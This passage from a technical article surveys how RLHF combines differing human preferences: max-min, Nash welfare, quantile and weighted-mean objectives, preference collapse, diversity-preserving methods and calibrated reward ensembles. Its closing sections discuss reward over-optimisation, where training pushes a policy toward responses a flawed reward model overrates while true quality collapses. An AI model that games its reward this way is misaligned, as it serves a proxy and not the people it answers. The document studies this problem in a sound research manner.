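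The 15% benefit from this claim being false, because DPRM gives response C a lower score for misleading them. A developer who wants the policy to give the answers most people favour should train on win rates instead.

### Maximising the reward of the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replace the mean over groups with the minimum:

$$\max_\pi\ \Big[\min_k\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

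This follows the egalitarian principle that a society should do as well as possible by its worst-off members. The minimum is taken over averages across all prompts, so a group can lose on some prompts if it gains enough on others.

In the example with two types, any policy that favours the response one type likes best harms the other type, so the max-min policy is the reference policy. Maximising the minimum reward is more useful if the compromise is worth 0.3 to everyone instead of 0.

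| β = 0.1 | Best policy for the mean | Best policy for the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Type A's favourite | 73% | 4.5% |
| Type B's favourite | 0.02% | 4.5% |
| Compromise | 27% | 91% |
| Type A's average reward | 1.54 | 0.27 |
| Type B's average reward | −1.38 | 0.27 |
| **Population average** | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Max-min lowers the population's average reward by 0.10 and raises type B's average by 1.65. This tradeoff looks good here, but the objective doesn't depend on group size, so it would also allow much worse ones. A group with 1% of the population would get the same protection as type B, however much reward the other 99% lost.

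The max-min policy is also the best policy for some weighted mean. In this example, the weights are 50% and 50% instead of 60% and 40%. Chakraborty and colleagues make the connection through distributionally robust optimisation, which optimises for the worst case among all possible weightings of the groups. The weights come from the rewards rather than from the developer's choice, and a group gets more weight when it would otherwise be the worst off.

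### An impossibility result

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their method with a theorem about standard RLHF. They compare the policy it produces with one tuned only for group u, and measure the difference in group u's objective. Let P_k be the distribution of group k's choices, p_k its share of the population and TV the total variation distance. They then state the bound

$$\mathrm{gap}_u \ \ge\ \frac{C}{\beta^2}\sum_k p_k\,\mathrm{TV}(P_u, P_k)$$

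where C depends on the features of the reward model and on the policy. The bound is larger for groups that are smaller or have more unusual preferences.

The claim is too strong when there are more than two groups. Suppose three equally large groups choose one of two responses 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The pooled rate is 50%, so standard RLHF learns the middle group's preference exactly and leaves that group no gap, but the formula gives it a positive gap. This can't happen with two groups, because the pooled rate always lies between theirs.

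Even where the bound holds, it isn't an argument for max-min in particular, because no single policy, including the max-min policy, can be best for two groups that want different policies.

### Tests of max-min training

The training method first sorts annotators into groups by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their labels. In every round, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy with PPO on that group's reward alone.

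In a small test, GPT-2 continued film reviews for a population in which 80% wanted positive sentiment and 20% wanted brevity. Standard RLHF produced positive but long text, while max-min training produced positive, short text. This was an easy case because the majority barely cared about length and the minority barely cared about sentiment. Training on the mean of the two groups' rewards might also have worked.

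A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. When the two groups were the same size, a pooled reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times the size of the other, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues then tuned policies for three pairs of groups, P1, P2 and P3. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with the untuned model's from each group's point of view. The table gives the win rates for the group that was the minority when the split was uneven.

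| Pair of groups | Standard RLHF, ten to one | Standard RLHF, even split | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| P2 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| P3 | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

The paper's claim of a 33% improvement for minorities matches the relative rise from 45.1% to 60.0% for P1. But its description of the training data suggests that the max-min reward models learned from an even split of users. Compared with standard RLHF on an even split, the gains are 8, 2 and 3 percentage points. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so if each prompt gave one comparison, every win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

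The experiment also does not include a policy trained on the average of the two learned rewards. Some or all of the improvement may therefore come from identifying the groups, which training on the mean would also allow, rather than from protecting the worst-off group.

### Nash welfare

A less drastic alternative multiplies people's rewards instead of adding them. If U_k(π) is type k's average reward under the policy, the Nash welfare is

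$$W(\pi) = \prod_k U_k(\pi)^{p_k}$$

Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The mean is 2 for both, but the Nash welfare is 2 for the first and √3 ≈ 1.73 for the second.

Differentiating log W shows that each type's reward gets a weight of p_k/U_k during training. If a type's average reward halves, its weight doubles. Nash welfare therefore favours people who are doing badly but, unlike max-min, doesn't give them all the weight.

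It also doesn't need a common unit, because doubling one type's rewards multiplies the welfare of every policy by the same factor and leaves the order of the policies unchanged. Annotators who choose very consistently, and so have large Bradley-Terry rewards, don't gain influence as they do with the mean. But all the averages must be positive. Otherwise, two equally large types with averages of −1 and −4 would have the same welfare as two with averages of 1 and 4.

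Like the mean, Nash welfare and max-min need more data than one comparison from each person. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person, or a choice of the best of three responses, can reveal the types under suitable assumptions about the rewards.

### Variance penalties and low quantiles

Developers can also work with the distribution of rewards for each response, without sorting people into groups. One option is to subtract a multiple λ of the variance:

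$$\bar r(y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_u\big[r(y;u)\big]$$

Response A, which gets a 1 from 90% of people and a −3 from 10%, has the same mean as B, but its variance is 1.44, while B's is 0.04. B therefore scores higher for any positive λ.

But unusual enthusiasm raises the variance as much as unusual dislike does. Suppose everyone gives one response a −1. A second response also gets a −1 from 90% of people, but the other 10% find it helpful and give it a 1. The second is better for some people and worse for nobody. Its mean is −0.8 and its variance is 0.36, so with λ = 1 it scores −1.16, below the first response's −1, and the penalty would train the policy to stop helping the minority.

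A low quantile doesn't have this fault, because raising someone's rating can never lower it. For a chosen fraction α, the quantile is the lowest reward t such that at least a share α of people give the response t or less:

$$Q_\alpha(y) = \min\{\,t : P_u\big(r(y;u)\le t\big)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\}$$

At α = 0.05, response A scores −3 and B scores 0.5. But if only 4% of people objected to A, its score would rise to 1, and their objection would have no effect on it. Averaging the lowest 5% of ratings would avoid such a sharp cut-off.

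Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a low quantile on harmful requests. They trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels together, then scored pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot. They also measured how often each model agreed with human labels of helpfulness on harmless prompts.

| Reward model | Score | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
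|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten reward levels | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten reward levels | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the quantile in the model with ten reward levels reduced its preference for harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of helpfulness accuracy. The standard reward model's figure was 25.1%, and its accuracy was 2 points higher. In the mean-and-variance model, the 0.01 quantile equals the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, so that result is the closest thing here to a test of a variance penalty. Using the quantile in that model reduced the preference for harmful responses by less and lowered accuracy by 2 points.

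Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a policy on any of these scores, and a trained policy might produce harmful responses that the quantile doesn't penalize. Also, the disagreement in their data was between two labelling standards, helpfulness and harmlessness, so it is an open question whether a low quantile would protect a minority of people as well as it protected the harmlessness standard.

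### Why a ranking may need a weighted average

Max-min, Nash welfare, variance penalties and quantiles all depend on the zero point of each type's reward scale. Comparisons can't reveal that zero point, because they depend only on differences in reward. Shirali and colleagues argue that this rules out every method of combining rewards except a weighted average.

In the following example, two equally common types score two responses. Each cell gives type A's reward and then type B's.

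| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 1's lead in the mean | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Add 1 to type A | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | Response 2 |
| Add 1 to type B | 3, 1 | 0, 2 | 1 | Response 1 |

Each row fits the same comparisons equally well, but the max-min winner changes between rows. Multiplying the two rewards gives the same winners as max-min in all three rows. With a variance penalty of λ = 1, response 2 wins in the first two rows and response 1 wins in the third.

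The general proof starts from the requirement that adding a constant to any type's rewards must not change the ranking. The difference between two responses' combined scores can then depend only on the gap in each type's reward. Gaps add up: the gap from y to y″ is the gap from y to y′ plus the gap from y′ to y″. The combined score must add up in the same way, and a continuous function with this property is linear. (Strictly, an increasing function of a weighted average, such as its cube, would also give the same ranking.)

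Shirali and colleagues conclude that the mean is the natural choice, because any other weighted average counts some people more than others.

### Fixing the zero with a baseline

The argument applies to rewards learned from comparisons. Ratings on a shared scale have a zero, as long as people use the scale in the same way, so a developer with DPRM's six categories could reasonably use max-min or a quantile.

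With comparisons, a developer can fix the zero by measuring each type's gain over a baseline, such as its average reward under the reference policy:

$$g_k(y) = r_k(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r_k(y')\big]$$

A constant added to type k's rewards cancels out. If the reference policy gives the two responses in the table equally often, response 1 changes the types' rewards by +1.5 and −0.5, and response 2 changes them by −1.5 and +0.5. Response 1 has the higher minimum in every row. The proof assumes that a response's combined score depends only on people's rewards for that response, so it doesn't exclude this method. Here, the score also depends on their rewards for the other responses the reference policy might have produced.

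However, the reference policy now influences what counts as fair. If that policy gave response 2 in 90% of cases, response 2 would have the higher minimum. The baseline therefore needs its own moral justification, and it decides the outcome in the Pell Grant example. Suppose there is no KL penalty, and let m be the probability that the chatbot mentions the grant.

| Baseline | Low-income students | High-income students | Max-min value of m |
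|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioning the grant | 10m | −m | 0% |
| A reference policy that mentions it half the time | 10(m − 0.5) | −(m − 0.5) | 50% |
| The best policy for each group | −10(1 − m) | −m | 91% |

The mean reward is highest when the model always mentions the grant, whichever baseline the developer uses. With the first baseline, max-min leads the model never to mention it, because only the high-income students' reward can fall below zero. This spares them a slight annoyance but denies the poorer students a large benefit. Max-min therefore helps the disadvantaged only if the baseline reflects their disadvantage.

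The last baseline measures *regret*, or how far each group falls short of what it could have had. Shirali and colleagues note that Chidambaram and co-workers have adapted DPO to minimise a form of worst-case regret. Regret gives more weight to groups with more at stake, which helps the low-income students here, but a group with extreme scores could again dominate.

### Who sets the weights

A developer who wants to favour a minority can also raise that minority's weight in the average, which avoids the problem of the zero. In the example with two types, type B's favourite has the higher mean if type B's weight is above 50%. Mentioning the Pell Grant has the higher mean if low-income students' weight is above 1/11, or about 9%.

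Shirali and colleagues treat the choice of weights as a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people extra weight. But developers set weights even when nobody discusses them. If only 5% of the raters come from low-income families and the developer doesn't reweight their ratings, students from those families get a weight of 5% and the mention loses.

With max-min, the developer makes this decision by defining the groups. Dividing a group in two doesn't change the mean, because the people and their rewards stay the same. But it can change the minimum a lot, because max-min protects a minority only if the developer treats it as a separate group. Chakraborty and colleagues fixed the number of groups at two, so any smaller minority within either group would have gone unprotected.

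Agreement on the weights wouldn't mean that the policy represents the population's views. Shirali and colleagues see a tuned policy as a tool for making decisions, and advise against using it to find out or represent what people collectively want, even when averaging is appropriate and the estimates are sound.

### When personalisation removes the conflict

Types A and B conflict only because one policy has to serve both. If the model knew which type each user belonged to, it could give everyone their favourite response, and both types would average nearly 2. Differences in preferred summary length are an obvious candidate for this kind of personalisation.

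Usually the model can only estimate the user's type. If it assigns a probability q to a student coming from a low-income family, mentioning the Pell Grant has an expected reward of 10q − (1 − q). This is positive whenever q is above 1/11, so the chatbot should leave the grant out only if the probability that the student's family is well off is at least 91%. Personalisation still relies on an expected reward, but averages over people who resemble the user instead of the whole population.

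Some conflicts remain even when the model has perfect information about the user. Shirali and colleagues suggest that a single policy may be better where a broadly accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A user may welcome a false answer that confirms their opinions, or instructions for harming someone else. The people harmed as a result may never see the conversation, so the user's reward does not account for them.

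Someone who rates a joke at −10 might mean that they don't want to hear it, or that nobody should tell it. Personalisation satisfies the first wish but not the second. The rating alone doesn't show which they meant, so a developer who plans to personalise answers should ask about both.

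## Loss of variety in the policy's answers

Suppose 55% of people prefer one response to another by a reward of 1, and the other 45% prefer the second by the same amount. A policy that reflected this population would give the first response 55% of the time. When training on the mean reward, however, the reward term is highest if the policy always gives the first response, because its mean is higher, and only the KL penalty counteracts this.

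### Small gaps in the mean

The mean rewards in this example differ by 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often, the tuned policy gives the first with probability σ(0.1/β):

$$\beta = 1:\ \sigma(0.1) = 0.525 \qquad\qquad \beta = 0.02:\ \sigma(5) = 0.993$$

At β = 0.02, the answer that 45% of people prefer appears less than 1% of the time. At β = 0.5 the policy matches the 55–45 split, but no single β makes it match the population on every prompt. A 90–10 split would need a β of about 0.36, and if everybody felt twice as strongly, the β needed for either split would double.

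Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the near-disappearance of minority views *preference collapse*. They point out that without a penalty, a 51–49 split is enough to make the policy give only the majority's answer, even with a perfect reward model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same argument about reinforcement learning in general, that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and a KL penalty only opposes it.

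### When a compromise is better than a mixture

A developer could instead train a policy for each user type and pick one at random for each answer, in proportion to the types' shares. In the earlier 60/40 example, each type has a favourite that the other dislikes, and both types value a third response at 1. At β = 1, the two approaches give these probabilities:

| | Type A's favourite | Type B's favourite | Compromise |
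|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of the types' policies | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Policy for the mean reward | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.56 |

The mixture represents the two types better, but users of both types are worse off with it if they get only one answer. Type B users would get type A's favourite 44% of the time. The comparison changes if users see three independent answers and keep the one they like best.

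| Average reward | Mixture | Policy for the mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Type A, one answer | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Type B, one answer | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| Type A, best of three | 1.74 | 1.66 |
| Type B, best of three | 1.40 | 1.27 |

A compromise therefore makes sense when people have to live with a single answer and an acceptable compromise exists. Variety is more useful when people can choose between answers, as in brainstorming or drafting. In some tasks, the goal is to represent people's views. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets, with residents split 50–30–20 between three positions. A planner who wants the model to predict how residents would answer needs those percentages, while a resident who wants to understand the debate needs a fair account of each position. Neither need applies to a factual question. If 10% of people believe something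 false, the model shouldn't assert it in 10% of its answers.

### Why the KL penalty is not an entropy bonus

Li and colleagues describe DPRM's KL penalty as an "extra entropy bonus" that stops the policy from converging on a single high-reward answer. A reader could easily conclude that it protects the population's variety of views. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows what the penalty contains:

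$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

The entropy H is highest when all responses are equally likely. The second term favours responses that the reference policy already gives often. Suppose that half the population prefers one response and half prefers another, equally strongly, so the two have equal mean rewards, but the reference policy gives the first one 99% of the time. An entropy bonus would move the tuned policy to 50–50, but the KL penalty keeps it at 99–1, because moving away from the reference policy would increase the penalty without increasing the reward.

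Xiao and colleagues find that such lopsided reference policies are common. In most pairs of responses they sampled from Llama-2-7B, one response was far more likely than the other. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* also proves that the optimal policy gives every response a positive probability if the reference policy does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. That is true only in the sense that these probabilities stay above zero. If two responses start out equally likely and differ by 1 in mean reward, the worse one keeps a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²² at β = 0.02, which is too low for it to appear in practice.

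### Evidence of narrowing

Much of the narrowing can happen before reinforcement learning starts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured how much responses varied after each stage of training in two related lines of models, Think and Instruct. Averaged over 15 tasks, Think had lost 62% of the base model's diversity after supervised fine-tuning, and Instruct had lost 38%. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned model, so its smaller loss partly reflects diversity it regained during further training. DPO then removed more diversity from Instruct than from Think, which had less left.

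Since the reference policy is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, even a strong KL penalty can only preserve the variety that is left.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied the narrowing of opinions rather than of wording. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with one answer for each side of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They tested the copies on new questions, including some about work and family, which they had left out of training.

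Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, even when they had initially leaned the other way. They also shifted towards the trained side when they answered in their own words. RLHF on Llama-3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini produced the same kind of shift.

The models also became worse at taking the other side when a prompt told them to. For a given number of training steps, a weaker KL penalty made this worse. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the view in the prompt. In a small share, it identified the right answer but didn't give it. Training the models only to identify the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and left their default opinions mostly unchanged. A developer therefore can't assume that users can get a minority view by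 asking for it, but may be able to fix this without changing the default.

### Narrowing from averaging and from any single reward

Neither of these studies trained a policy on the average of several people's rewards. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found large losses of diversity from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. Dierking and colleagues mostly used labels that all favoured the same side. The two studies show that training towards any single target can narrow a model's answers, whether or not that target is an average.

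The 60/40 example shows how to separate the two causes. The exponential of a policy's entropy is its effective number of answers, which is 3 if the policy gives three answers equally often and 1 if it always gives the same one.

| Effective number of answers | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Mixture of the types' policies | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Policy for the mean reward | 2.6 | 1.4 |

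Optimising for each type separately reduces the effective number of answers from 3.0 to 2.1 at β = 0.25, and averaging the types' rewards before optimising reduces it to 1.4. So averaging causes slightly less than half of the loss here. A policy trained for type A alone would be even narrower, with 1.1 effective answers. Averaging over people can leave a policy more varied than training on one person's reward would, but much less varied than the population.

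A developer could run the same test on a real model by training a separate policy for each group at the same β and comparing the groups' pooled answers with the mean-reward policy's answers.

### Matching the reward model's preferences

Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with the policy's own entropy:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \log\pi(y\mid x)\big] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}}$$

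The result is the probability that someone with reward function r would choose response y from all possible responses, under an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. Xiao and colleagues prove that the only other regularisers with this property add terms that don't affect the optimum.

This matches one reward function, but it may not match the choices of a population. If r is the mean reward in the 60/40 example, the formula gives 0.31, 0.14 and 0.56, the same as the mean-reward policy at β = 1 with a uniform reference policy. But if the members of the population chose for themselves, their choices would be split 0.44, 0.30 and 0.27, as in the mixture. Matching the mean reward reproduces the choices of a population in which everyone has average tastes. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to pooled comparisons would give 0.35, 0.22 and 0.43, which is somewhat closer to the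 population's actual split.

The pure entropy term also rewards nonsense, because most possible strings of tokens are meaningless. On OPT-1.3B, it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, from about 7 to 2,344. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the reference policy is above a threshold, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

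With this change, the gap between the policy's preferences and the reward model's, measured by KL divergence over pairs of responses, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. However, the Llama policy's average response length rose from 108 to 254, its perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and its measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The difference in length makes the entropies hard to compare, but these figures don't show that users would see more varied answers.

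Other methods give the policy more reward for rare answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome, so that training converges to probabilities proportional to reward. Two answers with rewards of 2 and 1 would appear 67% and 33% of the time. Like Nash welfare, this method needs positive rewards with a meaningful zero.

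Mohri and colleagues apply the entropy term to final answers instead of whole responses, so that 20 paraphrases of one answer don't count as variety. They show that the reward for an answer should then be higher the less often the policy gives that answer, which justifies a rule that earlier researchers used without proof. Their experiments on language models tested a different objective, which makes a model's answers agree with each other.

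All these methods can produce unwanted variety. Wu and Bodhwani warn that varied answers may include views the population doesn't hold, and that a narrow set of answers is right when most people agree.

### Setting the share of each view

Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose how often each view should appear. They maximise the usual reward with its KL penalty, subject to the constraint that the policy's views stay close to the chosen distribution. If s(y) is the view that response y expresses, t(s) is the target share of that view and π* is the ordinary RLHF optimum, an exact match gives

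$$\pi(y) = t(s(y))\;\pi^*\big(y \mid s(y)\big)$$

The second factor is the probability of y among the responses that express the same view. The policy therefore still learns to favour the better responses within each view, but it can't gain reward by dropping a view.

To use this in training, Dierking and colleagues have a language model judge which view each answer expresses, and update the policy with a method like PPO. In their experiments, the policy's reward for one cultural value rose while its views on another moved closer to their target. This is probably the easier case, because the reward did not directly favour either side of the value that had a target. The developer also has to know which views exist, trust the judge to recognise them and decide their shares. The shares can come from survey percentages, but the method works with any target, including one that gives a small minority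 a larger share.

### Reward functions calibrated to people's choices

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep several reward functions and train a policy for each. Their method doesn't need to know which annotator gave which label. It gives each reward function r_j a weight α_j and asks that, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward functions that prefer y equals the share of people who do:

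$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y) > r_j(x,y')\big] \approx P(y \succ y' \mid x)$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If 60% of people prefer y, reward functions that together have 60% of the weight should prefer it too. An ensemble is ε-calibrated if the average squared difference between the two sides is at most ε.

The ensemble can be small. Among k people drawn at random, the share who prefer y has a variance of at most 1/(4k), so some group of 25 people has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble unless P = NP.

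The program builds the ensemble one reward model at a time. The first model learns to predict the share of annotators who prefer each response, rather than just which response the majority prefers. Each new model learns to correct the remaining errors, and the program then recalculates all the weights. Eight models were trained for each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B. Ensembles of two to four models usually had a lower calibration error than any single reward function could achieve by ranking responses, and the gains tapered off at about six.

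That baseline is weak because, on a 60–40 pair, a reward function that only ranks responses has a squared error of at least 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 60% exactly. The ensemble is more useful once training begins, because policies trained on opposing rewards will give different answers, whereas a policy trained on the single Bradley-Terry reward will favour the majority's answer. Halpern and colleagues had the reward models rank 100 sampled responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed, but they didn't train policies on those rewards.

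Calibration on pairs also doesn't guarantee the right share of first choices. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers 1, 2, 3 and the other half ranks them 3, 2, 1. Every pair splits 50–50, and nobody puts answer 2 first. If people's rankings were completely random, every pair would also split 50–50, but a third of people would put answer 2 first. Two reward functions with opposite rankings are together perfectly calibrated to both populations. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which pairwise data can't overcome, and suggest asking people to rank more than two answers at once.

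The paper also proves that developers can remove extreme reward functions from an ensemble without losing too much calibration. To count as extreme, a reward function must disagree with people at least twice as often as the best single one does. No reward function can meet this threshold on MultiPref, where the majority side has an average of 63% of the votes. The best reward function would disagree with a random annotator at least 37% of the time, so an extreme one would have to disagree at least 74% of the time, but the worst possible one would disagree only 63% of the time. The theorem is more useful where people mostly agree.

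### The cost in mean reward

Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use the policies: show or combine all their answers, pick one policy to suit the user, or draw one at random according to its weight. In the 60/40 example, the choice between the last two matters more than the training method.

| Method | Type A's favourite | Type B's favourite | Compromise | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
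| Mean reward, β = 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.003 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Mean reward with an entropy term | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Target set to each type's first choice | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Ensemble, policy drawn at random, β = 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Ensemble, policy suited to the user, β = 0.25 | 0.98 for type A users | 0.98 for type B users | 0.02 | 1.98 |

The ensemble rows show results for an ensemble that has learned both types' rewards exactly. Drawing a policy at random lowers the mean reward by 0.85 compared with the first row, because many users get the other type's favourite. Picking the right policy for each user more than doubles the mean reward, but the system has to identify the user's type correctly about 74% of the time to do better than the compromise.

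Representation reduces the mean reward much less when there is no good compromise and the means are close. In the 55–45 example, a policy that gives the two responses in those proportions has a mean reward only 0.04 below that of the policy at β = 0.02. Representation reduces the mean reward much more when a minority has a lot at stake. A calibrated ensemble gives each person equal weight, however strongly they feel, so policies drawn from it at random would mention the Pell Grant in about one answer in five. The mean gain over never mentioning it would be 0.24, compared with 1.2 for always mentioning it.

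## Testing the tuned policy and updating it

The formulas for the best policy assume that the reward model predicts every mean rating correctly. Real reward models make errors, and training moves the policy towards responses they overrate. Over-optimisation begins when the reward model's score keeps rising but people's ratings don't. It can only be detected by collecting new ratings from people, which also go out of date as opinions change.

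### How optimisation finds errors

Suppose that a policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, all with a true mean rating of 0.2. The reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. Its score for any one response is right on average, but its highest score is not. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the best-scoring response has an expected score of

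$$0.2 + 1.77\times 0.3 \approx 0.73$$

Choosing that response adds 0.53 to the score and nothing to anyone's satisfaction. With 100 responses, the expected top score would be 0.95.

Usually the responses also differ in quality. If their true means have a standard deviation of 0.3 as well, the best-scoring of 16 has an expected score of 0.95 and an expected true mean of 0.57. Half of its lead over the average response is real, and choosing from more responses would still improve the true mean, though by less than the score suggests. True quality falls only if the errors are worse than this, for example because they grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Lang, Huang and Li (2024) point out in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* that PPO more than doubled the average response length on the AlpacaFarm benchmark, so the reward model had to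 score text unlike its training examples.

When a population-level reward model scores a response too high, many of the errors will come from underestimating how many people object to it. Response A, for example, misleads a tenth of its readers. If 10% of people would give it a −3 on DPRM's scale but the model predicts only 2.5%, it will score 0.9 instead of 0.6, an error of 0.3. Training favours responses whose critics the model has overlooked, and those critics are likely to come from groups that supplied few ratings.

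The KL penalty limits how much errors in the reward can inflate the policy's average score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy at KL divergence K from the reference policy can raise its average reward by at most σ√(2K). The same argument works for errors. Choosing the best of 16 responses gives a KL divergence of ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.84, so errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 can inflate the average score by at most 0.57, slightly more than the 0.53 in the example. The limit also applies to real improvements, so a stronger penalty reduces them too.

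### Evidence on over-optimisation

Experiments on over-optimisation usually replace people with a large "gold" reward model, because nobody could afford human ratings at every stage of training. Aouad and colleagues used one with 70 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices in up to 300,000 pairs of responses. For each of 128 new prompts, each small model then picked the response it scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates. The researchers varied the number of candidates and recorded the highest average gold score each small model reached.

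That peak rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is better evidence of sharply diminishing returns than of the exact curve. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

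In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the achievable gain is proportional to the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller. The KL divergence that a dataset justifies therefore grows only with the logarithm of its size, and doubling the number of comparisons justifies an increase of about 0.7. This result is a guide for one reward function, since a single gold model contains no disagreement. They also selected from existing responses instead of training a policy, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

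Their result extends a 2023 experiment in which Gao and co-workers found that the gold score rose and then fell as the square root of the KL divergence increased. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes similar behaviour in RLHF, DPO and selection among sampled responses, across a range of model sizes.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO on a 70-million-parameter reward model, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001). Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, the gold score collapsed and became negative, but the reward model's own score did not indicate the collapse. These models are tiny by current standards, so we can infer little about a modern system from the point at which the collapse occurred.

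### Disagreement and ignorance

A developer might try to avoid unreliable scores by measuring how uncertain the reward model is. This requires distinguishing uncertainty due to limited data from disagreement between people.

Collecting more data does not eliminate disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that their distributional models would still predict a spread of rewards with infinite data. Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs and found that over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or the meaning of a vague prompt. Errors in the responses contributed to disagreement in only 14% of the disputed pairs from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2.

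The reward model's epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data, and an ensemble can be used to estimate it. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that were trained on the same preferences but scored the same responses differently, because the data were limited and training involves randomness. *RewardUQ* describes a version that needs less compute, in which several small scoring networks share one language model. An extra term in the loss keeps each network near its own random starting point so that they don't all become the same.

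An ensemble of models that each predict a whole distribution can measure both. If model j predicts ratings with mean m_j and variance v_j, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_j[v_j]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_j[m_j]}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

Suppose that ten such models judge response A and a new response, D.

| | Response A | Response D |
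|---|---|---|
| Predictions | All ten models: 90% of people give it a 1 and 10% a −3 | Nine models: everyone gives it a 1. One model: everyone gives it a −3 |
| Mean reward | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Disagreement | 1.44 | 0 |
| Ignorance | 0 | 1.44 |
| Effect of more ratings | Confirm the split | Show which models are wrong |

Averaging the ten predictions gives the same distribution for A and D, with 90% at 1 and 10% at −3, so a developer who kept only the average couldn't tell them apart. The difference matters because a few ratings would settle the question about D, but ratings can't decide whether A's benefit to most readers justifies misleading the rest.

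### Penalising the wrong spread

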